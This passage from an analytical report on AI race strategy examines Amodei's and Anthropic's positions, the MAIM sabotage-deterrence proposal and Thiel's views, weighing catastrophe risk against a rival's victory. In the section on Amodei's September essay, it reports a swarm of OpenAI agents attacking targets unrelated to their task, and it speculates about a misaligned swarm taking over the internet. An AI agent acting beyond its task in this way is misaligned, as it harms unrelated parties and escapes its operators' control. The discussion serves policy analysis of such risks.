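Even if Amodei meant that dictatorship is worse, he was comparing it mainly with attacks that kill millions. A biological attack that killed ten million people would be an appalling crime, but more than 99% of humanity would survive it. Someone can think permanent dictatorship is worse than such an attack and still think extinction is far worse than either. Amodei does mention one biological danger that might cause extinction, "mirror" organisms built from reversed molecules that nothing on Earth could digest, but he calls such risks obscure. He doesn't include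 loss of control in the comparison. The seizures of power he does include cover coups in democracies as well as Chinese conquest.

### A lead to spend on safety

Amodei now acknowledges that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, a trade-off that he and Altman had left out in 2024.

Even so, in January Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on. He saw room only for a "slight moderation" in the pace. Democracies could delay China by a few years by denying it chips and chip-making equipment, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully. He didn't expect the delay to last longer, because China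 would eventually make its own chips.

This plan is close to Aschenbrenner's healthy lead, but it relies more on slowing China than on speeding up the United States. It avoids a trade-off only if democracies use the time they gain for safety research. Amodei wants them to stay far enough ahead to beat the autocracies "comfortably", but he doesn't say how far that is. If chip controls produce a three-year lead and the government insists on keeping two and a half years of it, safety researchers get six months.

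### The February change to Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer (2026) in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

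The reasoning resembles Vance's about China, and it can be sensible for a single company. But if two companies are a month apart and both follow the rule, neither pauses, because neither has a significant lead. This is true even if both would gladly stop together.

The competitor could also be American. OpenAI overtaking Anthropic would not be a rival victory as defined here, so fear of dictatorship can't justify the rule in that case. Anthropic would need another reason, such as a belief that it is more careful than OpenAI or that it can influence the industry only while it is near the front.

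In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave a general defence of revising such policies. He wrote that with a fixed list of requirements, rules that matter little could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work while the biggest dangers went unlisted. This is a good reason to change the list of safeguards as researchers learn more, but not to make a pause depend on how close the competition is.

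### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, argues for stricter controls on China. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and says Chinese developers stay that close by smuggling American chips or renting time on them in data centres abroad, and by copying American models through *distillation*. In this case, distillation means opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, collecting a model's answers and training Chinese models on them.

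The American advantage is largest in computing power. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A separate study estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector. The first estimate compares what two chip companies make, while the second compares what two countries can use.

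Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028.

| | Commanding lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Closes the loopholes and stops distillation | Leaves the loopholes open or loosens controls |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Balance of power | American AI runs much of the world economy and deters aggression | China adopts AI faster, gains in cyberwarfare and sells cheap systems worldwide |
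| Safety | Democracies have time to set rules, and more influence over safety in China | Companies feel pressure to skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate |

On this account, a larger lead reduces both dangers, so there is no trade-off and R hardly matters. Anthropic supports the point about safety with evidence on Chinese practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to fear misuse of Chinese models, but they are weak evidence on whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

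The second scenario is also much milder than the paper's introduction suggests. In the introduction, Anthropic says China might overtake America, which it calls an "authoritarian triumph". In the scenario, China is slightly behind in capability and ahead in adoption, and neither country dominates the other. By this report's definitions, this is coexistence, though a tense and unpleasant kind. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to speak of a continuing contest. A contest with no finish line gives the side that is behind time to recover, but Anthropic argues that the advantage compounds because more computing power lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms.

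In the first scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. If democracies were giving up some of their lead for safety, as Amodei proposed in January, the lead should be shrinking or at least holding steady. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but doesn't describe them using any of that time to slow down.

### The coalition and the power to block a model

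In June Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition of democracies. This time he set out members' duties to one another, including mutual defence, and their duties at home, including safeguards against AI-powered repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the plan as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

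Amodei also suggested how large a decisive lead might be. He wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Even the upper end of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a year short of that gap, and a Chinese lead of a few months is much shorter still. He could reply that a few months will matter more once AI systems build their successors, but his example would then understate how much advantage a three-year lead gives.

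In the same essay, Amodei went beyond the transparency laws he had previously favoured. He proposed that independent evaluators test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block a release if it judged the danger unacceptable. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. He mentioned no exception for a close race with China, so he apparently accepted that a regulator might sometimes slow the United States down. But a company whose release was blocked could still train the model and use it internally.

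### The September call to slow down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster rather than a catastrophe in the sense used here, but he expected the possible damage to grow as the technology advanced.

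His plan had three steps, which he thought need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
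3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He believed a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

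The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* says the third step has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on self-improving AI. Amodei modelled it on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see whether the AI there is training its successor or answering questions about recipes. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei also considers secret non-compliance a danger.

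The first reactions from the US and Chinese governments were discouraging. Trump rejected a slowdown. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That reading is understandable, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while arguing that the United States should limit China's supply of chips.

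### Would China catch up?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei had already tried to answer the objection that a slowdown would let Beijing overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation.

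The New Indian Express complains that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The aims are compatible, since a country can slow itself by a year and its rival by two, but achieving both would be hard. The next table shows who would be ahead after a delay of one or two years if China continued at its own pace. The current gap comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American developers. The last row uses the lead that Anthropic hoped to secure by 2028.

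| American lead before the delay | After a one-year delay | After a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 months | China ahead by 5–6 months | China ahead by 17–18 months |
| 13–14 months | United States ahead by 1–2 months | China ahead by 10–11 months |
| 12–24 months | Anything from level to United States ahead by 12 months | Anything from China ahead by 12 months to level |

Slowing down by a year without giving China the lead is possible only if chip controls work well, and slowing down by two is hard unless China slows down too. These controls also work gradually, because they do not remove the chips China already has, while Amodei feared serious trouble within six to 12 months.

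The table probably overestimates how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American models, techniques and published ideas. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that will matter more once companies use it to run automated researchers.

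The New Indian Express also draws on a model of AI races, apparently the one by Roussel and colleagues. In one case, the leading country pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper says that in the model the sprint ends when the country behind fears catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. It complains that Amodei wrote much more about chips than about sharing incident reports with Beijing. A supporter of chip controls could answer that the controls only have to stop China from winning, not from sprinting. But a Chinese sprint could still end in loss of control, so the controls do less to prevent catastrophe than to prevent a rival's victory.

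Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long researchers need to make superintelligence safe. A strong lead may be enough if they need a year or two, but only an agreement with China can provide ten years.

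### How much Amodei's position changed

Amodei's view of the right pace changed. In January he thought a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he called for one that would gain a year or two. He also became more willing to negotiate. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI and saw biological weapons as a possible exception, whereas his September plan allowed for a full pause.

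Amodei kept the condition that democracies must stay ahead. In January he wanted them to use part of a lead for safety, and in September he promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. In a follow-up on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

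The change would be expected if Amodei had raised his estimate of the danger from moving fast but had not changed his view of Chinese rule. Suppose that in January he thought full speed added 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk and averted 10 points of rival-victory risk, compared with a moderate slowdown. Full speed would then be better if R was below 0.6. If by September he thought it added 12 points of catastrophe risk and still averted 10 of rival-victory risk, full speed would be better only if R was below −0.2. With R at 0.3 throughout, he would oppose the slowdown in January and support it in September.

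The industry agreement in his second step would also fix the weakness in Anthropic's own policy. Two companies that refuse to pause without a significant lead can both slow down if each can see that the other is doing so, which embedded evaluators could check. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic had, on its own, postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks. That is much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, but more than the February policy required of a company in a close race.

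### What a 25% chance of disaster implies

Press reports have quoted Amodei as putting the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%. We can infer little about R from that estimate, though people often treat it as an admission that he would risk extinction to beat China.

The 25% chance of things going "very badly" may include outcomes other than catastrophe, since Amodei's list of dangers includes permanent dictatorship, plagues and economic collapse. If 10 of the 25 percentage points are for Chinese dominance and 5 are for disasters that humanity survives, the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

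The formula also requires the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and restraint, but Amodei's 25% is a single total. If all of it is catastrophe risk and the estimate assumes that democracies race, then racing adds at most 25 points, because restraint can't reduce the risk below zero. The next table gives the reduction in rival-victory risk that racing would need to achieve.

| Catastrophe risk if democracies hold back | Added by racing | Reduction needed if R is 0.5 | Reduction needed if R is 0 |
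|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 points | More than 50 points | More than 25 points |
| 15% | 10 points | More than 20 points | More than 10 points |
| 22% | 3 points | More than 6 points | More than 3 points |

Amodei could hold any of these views and still consider extinction much worse than Chinese rule. His 25% estimate would imply a negative R only if he also favoured racing while thinking that it raised the risk of catastrophe by more than it lowered the risk of a rival's victory.

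In November Amodei rejected the idea of a fixed probability. He wrote that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, unlike a roll of the dice, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He also believes that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, because other companies copy its precautions to attract staff and customers. If he is right, Anthropic's work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and he can justify that work without taking any view about China.

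He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This suggests that there is a level of danger he would not accept even to prevent a Chinese victory, though the promise covers only his own company and he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him.

### Mowshowitz's objections

In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz made fun of the January essay's ending, in which Amodei expresses faith that humanity finds the strength it needs at the last minute. Mowshowitz wrote that Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer have a similar record. The joke is a little unfair, because Amodei proposes pages of defences first. But Amodei also says that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, without estimating how much the defences would help.

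A reader's comment on the same post concerns the theory behind those odds. Amodei accuses pessimists of a hidden assumption that AI will single-mindedly pursue one goal, and replies that real models have messy, humanlike personalities picked up from human writing. The commenter says pessimists have carefully argued for this conclusion rather than assumed it. If the pessimists are right, the personalities of today's models are poor evidence about superintelligence. Amodei doesn't rely entirely on his reply, since he thinks models with messy personalities could be dangerous too. Some might be paranoid or violent, or conclude from moral arguments that humanity should die.

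Mowshowitz made a more serious criticism in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Amodei has to believe competent operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example. But Amodei, he said, asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems, but he thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, and that by racing towards it the company encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The company's effect on the risk of catastrophe therefore depends on whether its example increases other developers' caution faster than its products increase their speed, which nobody has measured.

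### Repression at home and danger abroad

Amodei often cites the CCP's treatment of its own people, especially the Uyghurs, when he explains why China must not lead in AI. Critics object that a government can be cruel at home without wanting to rule anyone else. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and skilled engineers also decide who is powerful. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to keep control of AI if it becomes so strong that none of these matter.

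Amodei has a partial answer, since his argument about conquest rests on what a country with far better AI could do, and governments usually prepare for what their rivals could do because intentions can change. But an argument from capability alone would give China just as much reason to fear an American lead. Anthropic also points to Chinese conduct abroad, such as hacking foreign governments and companies and exporting surveillance technology to other autocrats, though this conduct falls far short of ruling the world.

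The CCP's record at home lowers R because it suggests what life might be like under the party if it gained lasting dominance. The record is much weaker evidence of whether China would try to dominate other countries or could succeed. If racing reduces the risk of a rival victory by 2 points but raises the risk of catastrophe by 3, R must be below −0.5 to justify racing, and even a reader horrified by the camps in Xinjiang may not put it that low.

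## Texts that compare authoritarian rule with annihilation: "Superintelligence Strategy" and Peter Thiel

Amodei calls AI-powered dictatorship too terrible to contemplate, but he never says whether extinction would be worse. "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, and a series of interviews with the investor Peter Thiel compare the two outcomes. Neither the paper nor Thiel states a preference for human extinction over tyranny, though a hasty reader could infer one from both.

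Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former CEO of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then CEO of the AI training data company Scale AI) wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which it says implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. It warns that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed unacceptable.

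"Superintelligence Strategy" warns against this reasoning. It says that if several powers took the gamble, the result would be "global Russian roulette". A figure caption calls omnicide, the killing of everyone, the worst foreseeable outcome, which puts the paper's own R above 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues also read the slogan more mildly than its literal meaning, that death is better than Communist rule. They take it to mean only that a *risk* of death is better than defeat.

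### Hook and Russell

The philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell argued about the literal version in 1958, in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell thought that if the only choice were between Communist domination and a nuclear war that might end humanity, the West should accept domination, because tyranny, unlike extinction, is temporary. Hook replied that survival on any terms was not the highest value. In "Trafalgar Square", a chapter of his autobiography, Russell wrote that Hook found the prospect of Russia ruling the world so dreadful that he thought it would be better for the human race to end.

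Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, it may be far better than the past. As an example, he contrasted the horrible reign of the Mongol ruler Genghis Khan with the admirable reign of Kublai Khan soon afterwards. He conceded that Hook could have found examples of the opposite, and that his own case rested more on hope than on logic.

The comparison depends heavily on how long the tyranny would last. Suppose permanent Soviet rule would be worth −0.5, but there was an even chance that Soviet rule would collapse and leave a world worth 0.8. R would then be 0.15, so someone could share Hook's horror of permanent Soviet rule and still agree with Russell about which risk to take.

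Hook (1962) explained in a *Partisan Review* symposium why he expected such rule to last. He argued that resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting him, and that a world regime would leave none. A Communist dictatorship would set up fake underground groups to trap its opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could order a town to hand over its resisters or be destroyed. People who had disarmed to avoid destruction would have the same reason to obey. This is an early version of the lock-in argument, with nuclear weapons in the role that later writers give to AI.

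The Soviet Union collapsed 33 years after the exchange, which somewhat supports Russell's view. But it never ruled the world, so its fall is weak evidence about whether a regime without foreign rivals would also have fallen.

By 1962, at least, Hook called it "patently absurd" to think that the West could choose only between nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror was holding and might last until both sides disarmed under inspection. He also warned that the West might end up both Red and dead. Another contributor to the symposium *The Cold War and the West* (1962) rejected both slogans while there were other ways to avoid the choice. When the diplomat George Kennan told an interviewer that it was better to be Red than dead, *Civil Defense* replied that the United States had so far been neither.

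### Kavka and Lackey

In the early 1980s the philosophers Douglas Lackey and Gregory Kavka tried to calculate whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons. Lackey compared the expected harm of keeping them with that of giving them up. Disarmament would make Soviet aggression more likely, but he thought an all-out nuclear war would be so much worse that disarmament was the better choice. Kavka doubted Lackey's estimates of what the Soviet Union would do to a disarmed America.

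Kavka also proposed a rule for cases in which people can tell which of two disasters is more likely but have no reliable probabilities. Under it, a country should choose the course most likely to avoid disaster, even if that course risks the worse of the two. Deterrence satisfies the rule if nuclear war under deterrence is less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament.

On the scale used here, Kavka's rule gives the same answer as setting R at 0, because only the chance of an acceptable outcome matters. Yet Kavka thought nuclear war was worse than domination. He meant the rule for disasters of roughly comparable size, and extinction may be too much worse than foreign rule for it to apply. If it does apply, an official could follow it and enter an AI race without believing that a rival's victory would be as bad as catastrophe.

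### A double-digit risk

Suppose racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the smallest double-digit figure. The break-even formula then gives these limits for R.

| Rival-victory risk averted | Racing is better if R is below |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 0.75 |
| 20 points | 0.5 |
| 10 points | 0 |
| 5 points | −1 |

In the last two rows, an official who races must think defeat is worse than extinction. The comparison Hendrycks and colleagues make between the gamble and the slogan is therefore right only if racing does little to prevent defeat.

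The Russian roulette passage adds that more than one country may gamble. If two powers each run an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance of catastrophe is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), which is higher than the one-in-six risk of a single turn at Russian roulette. With four powers, the chance is 34%.

The risk of catastrophe that a country's programme adds depends on what its rival would do, so an official who looks only at his own programme's 10% risk has the wrong figure. If the rival is certain to race, his programme adds 9 points, because it matters only in the 90% of cases in which the rival's programme causes no catastrophe. If his programme provokes a rival that would otherwise have held back, it adds all 19 points. If racing averts 10 points of rival-victory risk, it is the better choice when R is below 0.1 in the first case and below −0.9 in the second.

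The two risks may not be independent. If both countries train their systems in the same way, one flaw could ruin both, and the total risk would be closer to 10%. The race might also end before the slower side built anything dangerous. But each side's risk could rise above 10% if competition made it careless.

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer a limit of about three in a million, a figure they take from Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Compton reportedly set it as the highest acceptable chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He later recalled deciding that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. This was the same choice that Hook and Russell would later write about.

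So strict a limit is hard to justify with the formula. If racing would avert 40 percentage points of rival-victory risk, a country that refused to add more than 0.0003 points of catastrophe risk would have to value rival victory at more than 0.99999, almost as much as an acceptable outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues clearly think a rival's victory would be worse than that. Their limit makes sense if a country can prevent the rival's victory without racing, because racing would then avert very little risk, and they think they have found a way to do this.

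### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tries to become the only owner of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, because sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than protecting one.

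To keep the arrangement stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states prepare cyberattacks in advance and make clear which projects would provoke them. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill many civilians, and says states should leave ordinary uses of AI alone.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the builders to solve misalignment.

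Hendrycks and colleagues say superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage" in AI, and MAIM's threat of sabotage works only if this is true. MAIM therefore does not require anyone to worry less about a rival's victory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees that superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it, even if it posed no danger to humanity.

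Hendrycks and colleagues apply this to both sides. They reject a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would find an American monopoly as intolerable as Americans would find a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar case against Aschenbrenner's government project a few months earlier, but they treated the likelihood of a Chinese attack as a reason to negotiate, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make the threat more credible.

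Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But the proposal brings back part of the trade-off in another form, because a state that threatens to bomb a nuclear power's data centres accepts some risk of nuclear war to prevent a monopoly. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the attack is to succeed.

Suppose a rival's project, if nobody interferes, has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a 50% chance of ending in rival victory and a 40% chance of an acceptable outcome. Attacking it has a 20% chance of starting a war that would destroy nine-tenths of the value of an acceptable outcome. If there is no war, the attack either stops the project for good, which produces an acceptable outcome, or fails and leaves the odds unchanged.

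| Chance that the attack stops the project, if there is no war | Attacking is better if R is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.3 |
| 10% | −0.09 |

Even someone who thinks the rival's rule fairly tolerable has reason to attack if the attack is sure to work, partly because it also removes the risk of catastrophe. If the attack has only a 10% chance of working, the attacker has to think the rival's rule worse than extinction (a negative R). A threat that only such an attacker would carry out is not very credible, which is why much of the criticism of MAIM concerns whether sabotage would work.

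### Would the threat hold?

Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival's research programme before it has hurt anyone, whereas under mutual assured destruction states threatened to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. For MAIM to deter a rival, the state would have to discover the programme, recognise that it was close to superintelligence, be able to stop it, and be willing to risk war to do so. The rival would also have to know in advance which work would provoke an attack.

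Critics doubt several of these conditions. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and cite differing views in a commentary by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr and in an article by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Abecassis's title, *Refining MAIM: identifying changes required to meet conditions for deterrence*, suggests that he thought the proposal was incomplete but could be fixed. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were more pessimistic, and called their article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

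Rendall and colleagues, citing Wildeford and Delaney, question whether a state would have the will to attack. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Most officials have no experience of superintelligence and may regard it as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take the same risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

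If a system can go from human level to vastly superhuman in months, as Aschenbrenner expects, a government that waits for clear evidence may have very little time to act, but one that attacks on weaker evidence may start a war over a project that would have failed. A red line set earlier, for instance at a certain amount of computing power, would be easier to see, but it would forbid a lot of harmless work.

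Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. Most of the American writers discussed here have good reasons for wanting data centres protected from spies and hackers, but MAIM depends on rivals being able to get into them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten only a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state could try to protect its model weights from theft while leaving its power lines and cooling systems exposed, but a defence ministry seems unlikely to agree to that.

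A defender of MAIM can reply that sabotage doesn't have to be certain to deter. A government that sees a 30% chance of losing a trillion-dollar project to sabotage may decide to build something less provocative. The critics also have to say what would happen without MAIM. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rivals will try to stop a bid for monopoly whatever anyone recommends, agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack should make accidental war less likely. This is a good argument for discussing red lines with China, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep either country from building superintelligence.

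A forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, asks whether chips that are too dangerous for China to have might also be too dangerous for the United States. It also asks whether a treaty is worth pursuing, given that Hendrycks and colleagues want risks kept near Compton's threshold of three in a million. Deterrence by sabotage is probably much too crude to meet that threshold. Nobody could show that the chance of a failed deterrent, or of a nuclear war started by a successful one, was anywhere near that low.

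### Wang's "AI war"

In January 2025, two months before the strategy paper appeared, Wang's company placed a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling President Trump that America must win "the AI war". Like Trump's later slogan about whoever wins AI, the phrase leaves open how bad losing would be and what risks a country should take to avoid it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" warns against racing for a monopoly. That warning is in tension with the goal of winning, but the two are compatible if winning means having the better economy and armed forces. Competitiveness is one of the three parts of the paper's strategy, along with deterrence and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. A country can try to make more chips and put more AI into its army while agreeing that nobody should build superintelligence alone.

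Wars usually end when one side defeats the other, but MAIM requires each side to be confident that the other is not trying to do that. A Chinese official who read the advertisement and then the paper would have reason to doubt that American restraint would last. Wang also had a commercial interest in government spending on AI, since Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon. The paper is the better guide to his considered view because it discusses what could go wrong.

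### Thiel's two dangers

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was Facebook's first outside investor. Since 2024 he has talked often about two ideas from Christian prophecy. He uses Armageddon, the final battle, to mean human self-destruction by nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, and the Antichrist, a false saviour who comes to rule the world, to mean a totalitarian world government. He leaves open how literally to take either.

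In an interview recorded in October 2024, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, Thiel discusses two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist takes over the world. He thinks both have the same plot hole, because neither explains why anyone would submit. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches and people simply sell him their souls. Thiel believes a better explanation has been available since 1945. A would-be ruler could talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to prevent it, under the slogan "peace and safety".

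Thiel's main example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what it would take to survive if some future technology made mass destruction easy. Bostrom's answer includes effective global governance and far more intensive policing. Thiel says that stopping anyone from programming a dangerous AI would mean monitoring every keystroke everywhere.

The scientists who campaigned for international control of the bomb used the slogan "One world or none". Thiel thinks this is the same choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon", but worded to make world government sound like the only sane answer. He prefers the biblical version because both of its options are obviously bad, which pushes people to look for a third. In the interview he calls Antichrist and Armageddon "two incredible evils".

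### Worse, likelier or neglected?

Thiel often says that people should worry more about the Antichrist. In the transcripts, his reason is usually something other than a belief that tyranny is worse than extinction. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* describes him as warning that the world neglects "the biggest threat of all", but this is a columnist's summary.

Thiel gives his reason most clearly in the Hoover Institution interview, where he says that people should worry about both dangers, but if they had to choose, they should be far more worried about the Antichrist "because no one's worried about it". He gave the same reason in a July 2026 essay written with Sam Wolfe. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the Antichrist interests him "mostly because nobody else is talking about it".

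Thiel's main reason for worrying about the Antichrist is that the danger is neglected. Neglect is a good reason to pay attention to a danger, but it doesn't make the danger worse, so it has no bearing on R. A town with forty firefighters and no flood defences may gain more from a sea wall than from another firefighter, even if fire is the greater danger. But to choose between a policy that increases the risk of fire and one that increases the risk of flooding, the town needs to know how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The same is true of a policy that trades catastrophe against tyranny.

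Thiel comes closer to ranking authoritarian rule against annihilation in *Political Theology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in February 2024. He lists nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology, nanotechnology, killer robots and misaligned AI, and asks people to add a one-world totalitarian government, which he finds "at least as scary as the others". He makes much the same judgment about global controls on computing power when he compares them with AI itself.

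Thiel's remark suggests that he would put the value of a totalitarian world state fairly low, but not that he would prefer extinction. It could be read as saying that totalitarian rule is at least as bad as extinction, which would put its value at 0 or below. But fear, like Amodei's worry about seizures of power, can reflect likelihood as well as badness. If Thiel saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 20% chance of a totalitarian world state, he could find them equally frightening while valuing the world state at 0.5. Some of the other dangers on his list, such as climate change, would probably leave most of humanity alive.

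Thiel's own illustration suggests a value above 0. In the Hoover Institution interview, he imagines taxes in a world state that nobody could leave and compares it to East Germany with no escape. Few people think East Germans would have been better off dead. The lack of an exit would make such a state worse than East Germany, though, because many East Germans knew how people lived in the West and some fled there. Hook made the same point about resistance to Hitler.

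Thiel discussed the likelihood of global tyranny in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Cowen suggested that the world was more likely to collapse into disorder than to unite under one tyrant, and found it hard to imagine China taking over India. Thiel replied that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he too might have expected chaos and constant terrorism. Instead there was little terrorism, and governments gained new powers to watch people and track their money. He said it had become hard even to keep an illegal Swiss bank account.

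Thiel thinks the world has moved further towards "peace and safety" than towards chaos. His evidence is more about surveillance than about world government. Countries can share bank records without handing their armies to a single ruler, and in October 2026 the United States and China had got no further on AI than a channel for reporting incidents and a plan for more talks. Thiel gives no probabilities, and when Cowen asked what he would measure to judge whether the West could muddle through, he said he didn't think it was really an empirical question.

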